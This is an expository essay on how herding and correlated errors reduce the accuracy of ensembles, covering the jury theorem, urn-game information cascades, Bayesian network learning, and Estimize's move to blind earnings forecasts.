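# Herding and self-reference when ensemble members can consult the ensemble itself

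## How an ensemble corrects errors, and what consultation changes

An ensemble is a set of people or models that answer the same question, and the aggregate is the single answer produced by combining theirs. The aggregate can be a mean, a median, a majority vote, a consensus forecast, or the price in a market where people bet on the outcome. Examples of ensembles include juries, expert panels, stock analysts whose earnings forecasts a data company averages, and language models whose most common answer a software developer keeps. The aggregate is often more accurate than most of the members, because errors in different directions offset one another.

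An ensemble corrects errors only to the extent that its members' errors are independent, but members can often look at the ensemble before they answer. An analyst can look up the consensus, and a forecaster the market price. Consulting the others usually makes a member more accurate, since they may know something the member doesn't, but it can also make the aggregate less accurate.

A private signal is evidence about the answer that one member has and the others lack. Herding means moving one's answer toward other members' answers, and so giving one's private signal less weight. An information cascade is the extreme case, in which each new member gives the same answer whatever their private signal, so their answers add no new information. A blind forecast is one that its author makes before seeing the aggregate or anyone else's answer.

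### Why averaging works

Suppose that N members each estimate some quantity, and that each estimate is the truth plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero and have the same variance, σ². Let ρ (rho) be the error correlation, the degree to which any two members are wrong together: 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they are identical. The sum of the errors then contains N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

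$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]$$

The right-hand form is the more instructive one. Adding members shrinks the second term toward zero and leaves the first untouched, so averaging removes the part of the error that is peculiar to each member and keeps the part that they share. One can also express the result as an effective number of members, meaning how many independent members would give an aggregate of the same accuracy:

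$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho} \le \frac{1}{\rho}$$

For an ensemble of ten:

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean, as a share of one member's | Effective number | Ceiling, however large N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Correlated errors put a low ceiling on how much an ensemble can gain from adding members. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied mainly normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". At a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand-member committee concentrates no better than about ten independent voters. A modest cut in correlation can therefore help more than adding any number of members. Ten members at ρ = 0.2 have an effective number of 3.6, which no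 crowd at ρ = 0.3 can reach.

The formula assumes that errors average to zero over many questions. If every member always overestimates by the same amount, the mean overestimates by that amount too, however large the ensemble is.

### Majority votes

For yes-or-no questions, the counterpart is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With three voters who are each right two times in three, all three are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two with probability 12/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, or about 74%. Large numbers can make up for very weak voters. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) gives an example in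 which 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time produce a correct majority 98% of the time.

The independence condition requires that voter A be equally likely to be right whether or not voter B is right. Two accurate voters will often agree without violating this condition. It fails when they agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates N correlated voters by N_eff independent ones. On that approximation, the majority of a hundred voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time if they are independent. If their correctness has a correlation of 0.3, the majority is right about 64% of the time, hardly better than a single voter.

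A single correlation figure doesn't show whether the factor that voters share ever makes most of them wrong. If it makes them all a little better on some questions and a little worse on others, but never worse than a coin toss, a large enough majority still converges on the truth, as *Odds Law* notes. Adding voters doesn't help on questions where the shared factor pushes most of them to the wrong side. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) builds a version of the jury theorem around such questions. Each voter is right with probability p on "easy" problems and with probability 1 − p on "hard" ones, where the evidence misleads. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority converges to the share of problems that are easy.

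Suppose 80% of problems are easy and p is 0.7. One voter is then right 62% of the time, and a very large electorate is right 80% of the time, which is the limit however many voters are added. The correlation between any two voters' correctness is only about 0.11, but it still leaves the electorate wrong on one problem in five.

### Where the correlation comes from

Ensemble members can make the same error without communicating with each other. One cause is shared evidence. If several doctors read the same false-negative pregnancy test, they will all tell the patient that she is not pregnant, and more opinions based on that test won't correct the error. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in a courtroom. Even if jurors judge the shared evidence independently, a larger jury converges on the most natural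 reading of that evidence, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

Members with the same schooling, the same method or, for models, the same training also tend to make the same mistakes, even when their evidence differs. By the arithmetic in *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, a large family of related models whose errors correlate almost perfectly contributes about one effective vote, however many it casts. Language models do seem to share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

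Consultation is the remaining cause of correlated errors, and the only one that is herding. A high correlation among members' errors therefore doesn't prove that any member copied another. Secrecy doesn't guarantee independence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but doesn't remove causes that affect all the voters at once.

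Dietrich and Spiekermann make the difference precise by drawing the causes of opinions as a network of arrows. They prove that if no opinion causes another, the opinions are independent once one holds fixed everything that affects more than one of them, such as shared evidence, common schooling, and even the temperature of the room. Whatever still separates two members is private to each, and averaging can reduce its effect. Consultation violates the condition by adding an arrow from one member's opinion to another's. The first member's private error, arising from a slip or an odd piece of evidence, then passes to the second instead of staying with one person and averaging out. Shared evidence and shared make-up limit what an ensemble could have achieved in the first place, whereas consultation can reduce the independence it already had.

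### What a follower's agreement is worth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much weight a layperson choosing between rival experts should give to the number of people who agree with each. An observer faces the same question when many members of an ensemble agree. In one of Goldman's cases, a guru has slavish followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but even ten thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

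Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim at issue. On hearing that the guru believes H, the observer multiplies the odds on H by a likelihood ratio: the probability that the guru would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that the guru would believe it if it were false. On hearing that a follower believes it as well, the observer multiplies the odds again, by

$$\frac{P(\text{follower believes } H \mid \text{guru believes } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(\text{follower believes } H \mid \text{guru believes } H,\ H \text{ false})}$$

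For a slavish follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman points out that someone who adopts the guru's view only 80% or 40% of the time also contributes a ratio of 1, as long as the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower would have been less likely to adopt a false belief from the guru than a true one.

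Someone who partly copies an expert adds more evidence than a clone but less than an independent expert. Suppose the guru is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the odds on H start even. The guru's endorsement moves the odds to 4 to 1. If a second expert of the same quality agrees without having heard the guru, the odds rise to 16 to 1. A half-copier instead repeats the guru half of the time and otherwise relies on a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The half-copier will agree with the guru 90% of the time if H is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1. It takes between three and four half-copiers, all agreeing, to add as much evidence as one independent expert.

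The half-copier contradicts the guru only when relying on the private signal, so a contradiction is as strong a piece of evidence as an independent expert's and shifts the odds by a factor of 4 against the guru's answer. When ensemble members partly copy, their rare disagreements are much more informative than their common agreements, but a plain tally weights them equally.

Many writers on disagreement assume that several equally competent people count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues against this assumption, as Christensen and Lackey (2013) summarize in their *Introduction*. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, sets out her argument with a logic exam in which Beth answers a question and Chad copies her. Lackey holds that the value of Chad's answer depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied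 himself that she was good at logic, he exercised judgment, and his agreement is some further evidence even though his belief came from hers. If he copied her without any such judgment, his agreement is worthless, but then he was not thinking rationally and so was not Beth's equal. On Lackey's view, we can therefore explain the verdict in either case without a rule that dependent beliefs count for nothing.

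Much of this dispute is over what "dependent" means. If Chad checks the working, he is less likely to go along with Beth when she is wrong, so by Goldman's ratio his agreement counts. Goldman explicitly allows for this case. He describes two routes to a partly autonomous belief, one of which is to hear another expert's reasons, look for objections to them and find that the objections fail. Lackey is right that a belief can originate in someone else's and still be evidence. But this does not justify counting heads, because an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell whether Chad checked.

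Barnett also gives a case that Lackey's distinction does not cover. One person sexes chickens by their head movements, and millions of others do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. When the one person says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should be about evenly split, even though everyone is rational and no one has copied anyone else. Barnett discounts agreement that was predictable in advance, and once one strut-watcher has answered, the other strut-watchers' answers are predictable. Their agreement comes entirely from shared make-up, and the result matches the variance formula at ρ = 1.

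Estlund shows that voters who defer to the same opinion leader can still be independent of one another. In one example, the leader does not vote and is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time, and each agrees with the leader 60% of the time. Estlund assigns probabilities to the eight possible combinations of right and wrong so that both voters are right 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. If each voter would have been right only 55% of the time without the leader, deference has made them more accurate while leaving their votes independent.

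The example is valid but delicate. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong, and when the leader is right, they agree less often than chance would produce. These two departures from chance happen to cancel. The example also does not extend to a large electorate. If many voters' correctness is correlated with the leader's but uncorrelated with one another's, the squares of their correlations with the leader cannot add up to more than 1. In Estlund's example each correlation is about 0.10, so there can be at most 96 voters.

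Ordinary copying does not meet Estlund's condition, as he says himself. If readers side with a newspaper's editorials 70% of the time, regardless of whether the editorial is right, and the paper is right 70% of the time, each reader is right 58% of the time. Estlund calculates that a reader would have to be right at least 70% of the time for independence to hold, which requires knowing something about when the paper goes wrong. Without that knowledge, a very large electorate of such readers reaches the same verdict as the paper, whether or not it is right. *Are good leaders truly good*, a later paper on opinion leaders, concludes that the jury theorem can fail precisely because a leader is reliable.

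### Seeing evidence and seeing conclusions

So far, a member who consults the others has learned only their conclusions. Members can also share their evidence, which makes the calculation quite different. Suppose ten members each hold one private signal, with independent errors of variance 1. If they answer without consulting one another, the mean of their answers has an error variance of 0.1.

Suppose first that they pool their evidence and that each takes the average of all ten signals. Now everyone gives the same answer. The error correlation is 1 and the effective number is 1, which looks like a disaster, but each member's own variance has dropped to 0.1 and so the aggregate's is still 0.1. The group has lost nothing. (The effective number compares an aggregate with its own members, so one has to know how good the members have become.)

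Suppose instead that the first member announces an answer and each of the other nine moves halfway toward it. This is sensible for each follower, because averaging two equally good signals gives the best estimate available and cuts the follower's error variance from 1 to 0.5. But the variance of the ensemble's mean more than triples, from 0.1 to 0.325, because the first member's signal now makes up 55% of the mean instead of 10%.

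The aggregate got worse because one signal received disproportionate weight. If all ten members had first recorded blind answers and then moved halfway toward the mean of those answers, the aggregate would have stayed at 0.1 and every member would still have gained. Members who see only conclusions rarely know whether two matching answers rest on two pieces of evidence or on one piece seen twice. If they can also see the evidence, they can count the shared piece once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a sharing of sources, in which members grow more alike while each draws on a wider range of sources than before. Pooling does not correct bad evidence, so a misleading document that reaches every member misleads them all.

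### Following for information and following for reward

The nine followers in that example moved because they thought the first member knew something. People also follow for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as protecting their reputations. An analyst who expects to lose a job for being wrong alone, but not for being wrong along with everyone else, may publish a number close to the consensus despite disbelieving it. The two motives look the same from outside because both make published answers bunch together, but they need different remedies. Hiding the aggregate until members have answered deals with following for information. It does less about following for reputation, because an analyst can guess where the consensus will fall. Dealing with that motive requires changing the pay or the scoring.

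The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so they have no scoring incentive to shade a forecast toward the crowd for appearance's sake. They can still improve their scores by following the crowd when it has information they lack. Someone who copies an accurate market price onto every question gets the market's own score, which may be excellent, but contributes no evidence that the price did not already contain.

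## The urn experiments: people who see earlier guesses

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model in which sensible people follow one another into error, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. People in these models act one at a time, after seeing what everyone earlier did, and they want only to be right, not to fit in. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the idea into a game with two urns that is simple enough to work through by hand.

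Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B holds one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenter secretly picks an urn at random. Each participant in turn draws a ball in private, puts it back, and publicly guesses which urn it came from. Correct guesses earn money. Later participants know the earlier guesses but not which balls were drawn. Each draw is a private signal that indicates the correct urn with probability p = 2/3.

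### How two guesses outweigh a draw

An *a* ball is twice as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds on A. A *b* ball halves them. The odds start even. Suppose that the first two people draw *a* and the next two draw *b*:

| Person | Earlier guesses | Own ball | Odds on A | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | *a* | 2 to 1 | A |
| 2 | A | *a* | 4 to 1 | A |
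| 3 | A, A | *b* | 2 to 1 | A |
| 4 | A, A, A | *b* | 2 to 1 | A |

If the first two people guess A, everyone can infer that the first drew an *a*. They can infer the same about the second if people break ties by following their own ball, since a *b* would have left the second person with even odds. The third person then knows of two *a* balls. Drawing a *b* lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, which still favors A, so the third person guesses A with either ball. The fourth person learns nothing from that guess and faces the same decision, as does everyone afterwards, so an information cascade has begun.

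The first two balls may both have been misleading. To find out how often a cascade is wrong, take the participants in pairs. Both members of a pair draw the right ball with probability p², which starts a correct cascade, and both draw the wrong one with probability (1 − p)², which starts a wrong cascade. If they differ, their guesses cancel and the next pair starts again from even odds. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

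$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

At p = 2/3 this is (1/9)/(5/9), or 20%, however many people follow. The result depends a little on how people settle ties. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a more general formula, in which the chance rises to 2/7, or about 29%, if people toss a coin when the odds are even.

Fifteen people who guess without hearing one another would produce a correct majority about 91% of the time. If they instead guess in turn and hear the earlier guesses, they almost always end in a cascade, which is right 80% of the time. On average, only 3.6 balls influence the outcome. Later participants still do better by listening, since a single ball indicates the correct urn only 67% of the time. An endless line of people who hear one another is slightly more reliable than a majority vote of five independent people (79%) and less reliable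 than one of seven (83%).

The rest of the information is lost because a guess doesn't show how confident someone is. After two guesses of A, a third person who draws *a* has odds of 8 to 1 in favor of A and one who draws *b* has odds of 2 to 1, but both announce A. If participants announced their odds instead, the fourth person could work out which ball the third drew. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, prove for normally distributed signals that no information is lost if people's actions fully reveal their beliefs and each person sees at least the action of the person immediately before. The fifteenth person's belief would then be based on all fifteen signals.

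In theory a cascade is also easy to overturn, because the public evidence for it never grows beyond those two balls. Suppose a thousand people have guessed A, and the experimenter then announces the result of a test that is right nine times in ten and favors B. The odds on A fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9. Even drawing an *a* would raise them to only 8 to 9, so the next person guesses B, and so does everyone after them.

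### What people did with the urns

Anderson and Holt ran the game with six participants in a sequence. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses allowed one. Individual decisions fit the theory less well. In these data, according to Goeree and colleagues, participants went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it.

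These departures make the later guesses in a cascade slightly informative. At roughly those rates, each guess that joins the cascade multiplies the odds by about 1.08, whereas an independent draw would double them, so about nine such guesses provide as much evidence as one draw. A guess that breaks the cascade shifts the odds more, by a factor of nearly 1.6 in the other direction.

Professional traders might behave differently from students, since their work involves watching other people's decisions. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) compared 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 54 students at the University of Maryland. Each guess was worth $4 to a professional and $1 to a student. When following the theory meant guessing against their own ball, the professionals did so 49% of the time and the students 61%, but the difference was not statistically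 significant across sessions. On Anderson and Holt's urns alone, the figures were 69% and 90%. The two groups picked the right urn about equally often.

In other sessions, Alevy and colleagues added four *a* balls to each urn, which made drawing an *a* much weaker evidence than drawing a *b*. An *a* now multiplied the odds on A by only 1.2, while a *b* still halved them, so two *a*s and one *b* favored urn B. Simply counting guesses could therefore give the wrong answer, and when it did, only 44% of decisions followed Bayes' rule. The professionals had one advantage with these urns, in that 12% of their decisions to join a cascade supported the wrong urn, compared with 25% of the students'. They had no such advantage with the original urns.

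Alevy and colleagues found that professionals, but not students, were more willing to join a cascade when the people ahead of them had guessed sensibly in earlier rounds. This is close to the discrimination that Goldman requires before a follower's agreement counts as evidence. It also helps explain why the professionals lost so little by trusting their own ball. After two guesses of A and a private draw of *b*, the probability of urn A is 67% in theory. After allowing for the errors that earlier players actually made, Alevy and colleagues put it at 59% among the students and only 51% among the professionals.

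Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at two Californian universities. Each ball indicated the correct urn either 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. In theory, nearly every sequence should have settled into a cascade that never broke. Only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones did so. Typically, cascades formed, collapsed after a few guesses and formed again several times in a sequence.

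In 84% of the collapses, the person who broke the cascade held a ball that contradicted it. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, whereas a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones. But correction was slow, since nearly four in five broken wrong cascades were followed by another on the same wrong urn. Better signals made cascades last much longer. In one additional session, where the ball indicated the correct urn 3/4 of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that never broke.

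Goeree and colleagues explain this pattern with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and everyone allows for everyone else's mistakes. If π is a person's belief that the urn is A, the probability that this person guesses A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}$$

where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 people guess at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect play. Because a person with a contradicting ball is always somewhat more likely to break a cascade, every guess conveys a little information, and with enough people the public belief converges on the truth. The model fitted the data much better when it also let people overweight their own evidence. Participants treated their own ball as if it were about two and a half balls.

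Weizsäcker (2010) analyzed 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* and also found that people follow others too little. The average participant went against a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have earned, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

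The size of this effect is disputed. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker estimated the signals' accuracy and the starting odds from the data, although the experimenters had announced both. They argue that this can make rational participants appear irrational. Their objection doesn't apply to the broken cascades in Goeree and colleagues' long sequences, which can be seen without these estimates.

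Two guesses against one contradicting ball give odds of 2 to 1 that the ball is misleading. This is Weizsäcker's threshold, so the average participant is undecided at the point where the theory says a cascade begins. If everyone stuck with their own ball until the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1, a cascade would need a lead of three guesses instead of two. The chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 1/5 to 1/9, and the average number of balls that influence the outcome would rise from 3.6 to 7. Making the first few people guess without seeing earlier guesses would also increase that number.

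People who trust their own signal too much therefore guess less accurately themselves but help everyone who comes later. Someone who sticks with their own signal against odds of 2 to 1 is right one time in three, when following the earlier guesses would make them right two times in three. The classic model is right that the individual's interest conflicts with the group's, but it overstates how consistently people follow earlier guesses, at least when their signals are weak and following brings no reward beyond being right. The game also fixes the payoff for a correct guess, whereas in a market the price changes as people follow one another.

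### Whether better evidence breaks a cascade

If ordinary signals can break a cascade, better information should break it more easily. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Fragility of Information Cascades* (2008) with 96 students in Strasbourg. One line of participants guessed in sequence after drawing balls that indicated the correct urn 2/3 of the time. A second line saw the first line's guesses and drew balls that indicated the correct urn 4/5 of the time. Urn A had a 55% chance of being the correct one, which removed ties. In theory, people in the second line should always have followed their own ball, breaking any cascade it contradicted.

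They broke only about a third of the cascades. They broke at least half when the leading urn was ahead by two or three guesses, but fewer than one in six when it was ahead by four or more. Koessler and colleagues also paid some participants to state their beliefs, using a rule that works like the Brier score. In theory, these beliefs should have stopped changing once a cascade began, but they kept rising with each matching guess, almost as fast as if everyone had been reporting their own ball.

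The participants had some reason for this, because people in the first line did not follow as readily as the theory assumes. Only 24% of those with a contradicting ball followed a lead of one guess, and 64% followed a lead of two. If everyone with a confirming ball guessed what it indicated, three guesses of A in a row put the odds in favor of A at about 4.3 to 1. A contradicting ball that is right 4/5 of the time divides these odds by 4, which leaves them barely above even, so a member of the second line had little to lose by either following or refusing.

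The stated beliefs were still too confident. After four guesses of A, the same assumptions give odds of a little under 5 to 1, whereas someone who mistook each guess for an independent draw would put them near 20 to 1. People in these experiments seem to give too little weight to the first few guesses, and then treat a long run of agreement as though the people guessing had not heard one another. The second error is more serious for an ensemble because it discourages the best-informed members from dissenting once a mistaken consensus is well established.

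### When members watch one another repeatedly

Each participant in the urn game guesses once, but members of a real ensemble can often revise their answers, so new evidence might eventually correct an early mistake. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a group of n perfectly Bayesian members. In each period, every member receives a new private signal, chooses an action, and then sees what everyone else chose. Each member tries to be right in the current period and never acts just to extract information from the others.

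The probability of error eventually falls exponentially with time. For someone working alone, it is about e^(−rt) in period t, where r depends on the quality of the signals. If the n members of a group share their signals, it is about e^(−nrt), so the group learns n times as fast. If they see only one another's actions and the signals are normally distributed, Harel and colleagues prove that the exponent can't be better than −4rt, however large the group is. In the long run, the members' actions convey at most 4/n of their private information, or 4% in a group of a hundred.

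An early consensus on the wrong action is hard to break. If everyone has chosen that action for a long time, each member reasons that the others would have broken away had their signals been strong enough, and treats their continued agreement as evidence for it. The private evidence a member needs to dissent grows in proportion to how long the consensus has lasted. Private evidence for the right action also accumulates, but it can stay below this rising threshold for a long time. Harel and colleagues show that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, each member's private signals, considered alone, will almost certainly favor the right action. The members are rational and have no wish to conform, but they all keep choosing the wrong action until the consensus eventually breaks.

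The problem also appears early. Harel and colleagues consider larger groups whose members have weaker signals, so that the group's total information per period stays the same. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will stick to the first round's majority through any given number of later rounds. That majority is right at most 84% of the time, whereas members who pooled their signals would be right about 98% of the time after four rounds.

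Members in this model choose from a limited set of actions, so some information is again lost because actions are too coarse to show exactly what people believe. Dasaratha and He let each action reveal a person's exact belief, and find that much of the information can still be lost. In their simplest example, persons 2 and 3 both see person 1, and person 4 sees persons 2 and 3 but not person 1. Person 4 can't separate what persons 2 and 3 learned for themselves from what they both took from person 1. Person 4's best estimate gives person 1's signal a weight of 4/3 and the signals of persons 2 and 3 a weight of 2/3 each. This makes person 4 as accurate as someone with 3⅔ independent signals, instead of 4. If person 4 could also see person 1, they could subtract the duplicate and avoid this loss.

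The loss here is only a third of a signal, but it grows with the number of people in the middle. If a hundred people see person 1's guess, and a final person sees all hundred of their guesses but not person 1's, the final person does worse than someone with five independent signals. Without person 1, the final person would have had the equivalent of 101 independent signals, so one shared influence that they can't see removes nearly all of what they could have learned from the hundred.

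Dasaratha and He extend this to generations of K people who each see everyone in the generation before. In the long run each generation adds only 2 − 1/K signals' worth of information, which is 1.9 for a generation of ten and just under 2 for a generation of a thousand. Letting people see several past generations raises this limit to at most 4. These bounds don't cover every network, but when they applied the model to Facebook friendships at a hundred colleges, between 25% and 74% of the available signals were lost. They find that a mentoring scheme, in which older members pass on their private signals to newcomers, can recover almost all of the missing information.

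## Estimize: earnings forecasters who see the consensus

Players in the urn game can only guess A or B, so their guesses don't show how strong their evidence is. People who forecast a company's earnings give a number, which they can move a little or a lot toward other people's forecasts. Earnings forecasts also matter outside the laboratory, because investors judge a company's results against them.

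Estimize is a website, open since 2011, where anyone can forecast the quarterly earnings per share of public companies. It averages the forecasts into a consensus, which investors can also read on Bloomberg terminals. About a third of the forecasters are financial professionals, and the rest include students and people who work in other industries. They forecast one after another, and until late 2015 each could first open a page showing the company's past earnings, the Wall Street analysts' consensus, the current Estimize consensus and every individual forecast behind it.

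Estimize logged who opened that page. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, matched the logs to 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users. The forecasts concerned 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. A user counted as a viewer if they kept the page open for more than five seconds before forecasting. On average, 36% of the forecasts for an announcement came from viewers.

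### Better forecasts, worse consensus

To measure herding, Da and Huang compared the weight k that forecasters gave their private signal with the weight h that Bayes' rule would give it, with the rest going to the consensus. Forecasters who overweight their own signal (k > h) tend to be too high when they forecast above the consensus and too low when they forecast below it. Regressing forecast errors on distance from the consensus therefore gives a slope that estimates 1 − h/k. The slope was 0.42 for forecasters who hadn't looked at the page and 0.15 for those who had. Non-viewers thus gave their own signal about 1.7 times the Bayesian weight, while viewers herded more but still gave theirs about 1.2 times that weight.

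Individual forecasts were more accurate when the forecaster had viewed the consensus. On the same announcement, viewers' errors were 0.7 cents per share smaller than non-viewers', or 0.3 cents smaller after controlling for differences between users.

The consensus became less accurate. Da and Huang estimate that a consensus made up entirely of viewers' forecasts would miss by 3.8 cents more than one made up entirely of non-viewers' forecasts. The median miss was only 3 cents. The 3.8-cent estimate probably overstates the harm, because companies that are hard to forecast may attract more viewers. When Da and Huang compared each consensus's error with Wall Street's error on the same announcement, the difference shrank to about 0.8 cents.

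They also averaged each group's forecasts for each announcement, and the non-viewers' average was closer to the truth 59% of the time. But non-viewers made about 13 of the 20 forecasts for an average announcement. If all errors were independent and equally large, an average of 13 forecasts would beat an average of 7 about 60% of the time. People forecasting the same company share many errors, so the true advantage of having more forecasts is smaller, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 59% was due to viewing.

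Individual forecasts can improve while their average gets worse because the squared error of an average has two parts. If f₁ to fₙ are the forecasts, c is their mean and z is the actual result, then

$$(c-z)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-z)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-c)^2$$

The first part is the average squared error of the individual forecasts. The second is their diversity, meaning how widely they spread around their own mean.

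Suppose a company will announce earnings of 100 cents, and two forecasters have evidence that points to 94 and 104. If neither sees the other's forecast, their average squared error is 26 and their diversity is 25, so the consensus of 99 has a squared error of 1. If the second forecaster instead sees the first forecast and moves halfway toward it, the second forecast becomes 99. It is now off by 1 cent instead of 4, and the average squared error falls to 18.5. But diversity falls by more, to 6.25, so the squared error of the consensus rises to 12.25. The consensus is now 96.5, which is 3.5 cents off instead of 1.

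The Estimize forecasts followed this pattern. Viewers had a smaller average squared error than non-viewers in 54% of announcements, but their forecasts were more diverse in only 41%. Early errors also lasted longer when people looked. The consensus in the last five days was more likely to be wrong in the same direction as before when more of that period's forecasters were viewers.

Diversity helps only if it comes from information. Adding a different random number to each forecast would increase diversity, but it would increase individual errors slightly more, so the consensus would get worse.

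### The experiments of 2015

Users chose whether to look at other Estimize forecasts, and those who knew least may have looked most often. To keep this from biasing the results, Da and Huang ran experiments with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. The experiments hid the Estimize consensus and individual forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. These users could still see the Wall Street consensus.

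Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest forecast in time, at most 24 hours away, from a user who could see everything. They kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs. The pairing gave both groups the same number of forecasts, and the groups had similar records, with average past errors of 11.1 and 11.5 cents.

The sighted forecasts were individually about 0.2 cents more accurate and had an 11% smaller standard deviation, but the blind consensus was closer to actual earnings in 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang give a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but a one-tailed sign test gives about 0.02, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

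After blind users submitted a forecast, they could see the full page and revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, half of them revised within ten minutes, which let Da and Huang compare the same people's forecasts before and after they saw the consensus. In the 104 forecasts the researchers analyzed, users moved about 53% of the way to the consensus.

The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Revising made the individual forecasts more accurate on average for ten of the 13 stocks, and less diverse for every stock except the one where the two consensuses were equally accurate.

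The differences were small. The blind consensus was closer in ten cases, by a total of 3.2 cents per share, and the revised consensus was closer in two, by the same total. The drug company Gilead accounts for 2.9 cents of the revised consensus's total. For Apple, the blind consensus was closer by a hundredth of a cent. The pilot therefore shows that revising usually made the consensus slightly worse, but not that it increased the average error.

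### The switch to blind forecasting

In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until they submitted their own. It told users that their estimates might now be less accurate than their peers' average but would help build a better consensus. By 2021, Estimize's *The Most Accurate Earnings Estimates Dataset on the Planet* described the policy as "give-to-get", with contributors receiving free access to the data for each announcement they forecast. Contributors could still revise their forecasts after seeing others', and Da and Huang use each person's latest forecast, so even the consensus after the switch can include some herding.

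For the same 1,641 stocks, the Estimize consensus was more accurate than the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the four quarters after the switch. Where the Estimize consensus combined more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller, from 62% to 67%, and could be due to chance.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but some of the known changes should have made the crowd's task harder. According to Schafhäutle and Veenman (2024), in *Crowdsourced Forecasts and the Market Reaction to Earnings Announcement News*, the median age of forecasts in the crowd's consensus rose from 12.5 days in 2015 to 18.5 days in 2016, and older forecasts tend to be less accurate. They also cite research that found Wall Street's forecasts became less biased once Estimize covered a company, which would make Wall Street harder to beat. The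 experiments are still stronger evidence than the switch because they used random assignment.

### Ten forecasters and a running average

In a simple model, a moderate pull toward the consensus makes the consensus less accurate. Da and Huang (2015), in the working-paper version of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, consider forecasters with equally good, independent signals who report in turn. The first reports their own signal, and each later one mixes their own signal with the average of the forecasts so far. They prove that each mixed forecast is more accurate than the forecaster's own signal, but that the mean of all the forecasts is less accurate than the mean of the signals. If the pull toward the average doesn't weaken over time, the earliest signals also get the most weight.

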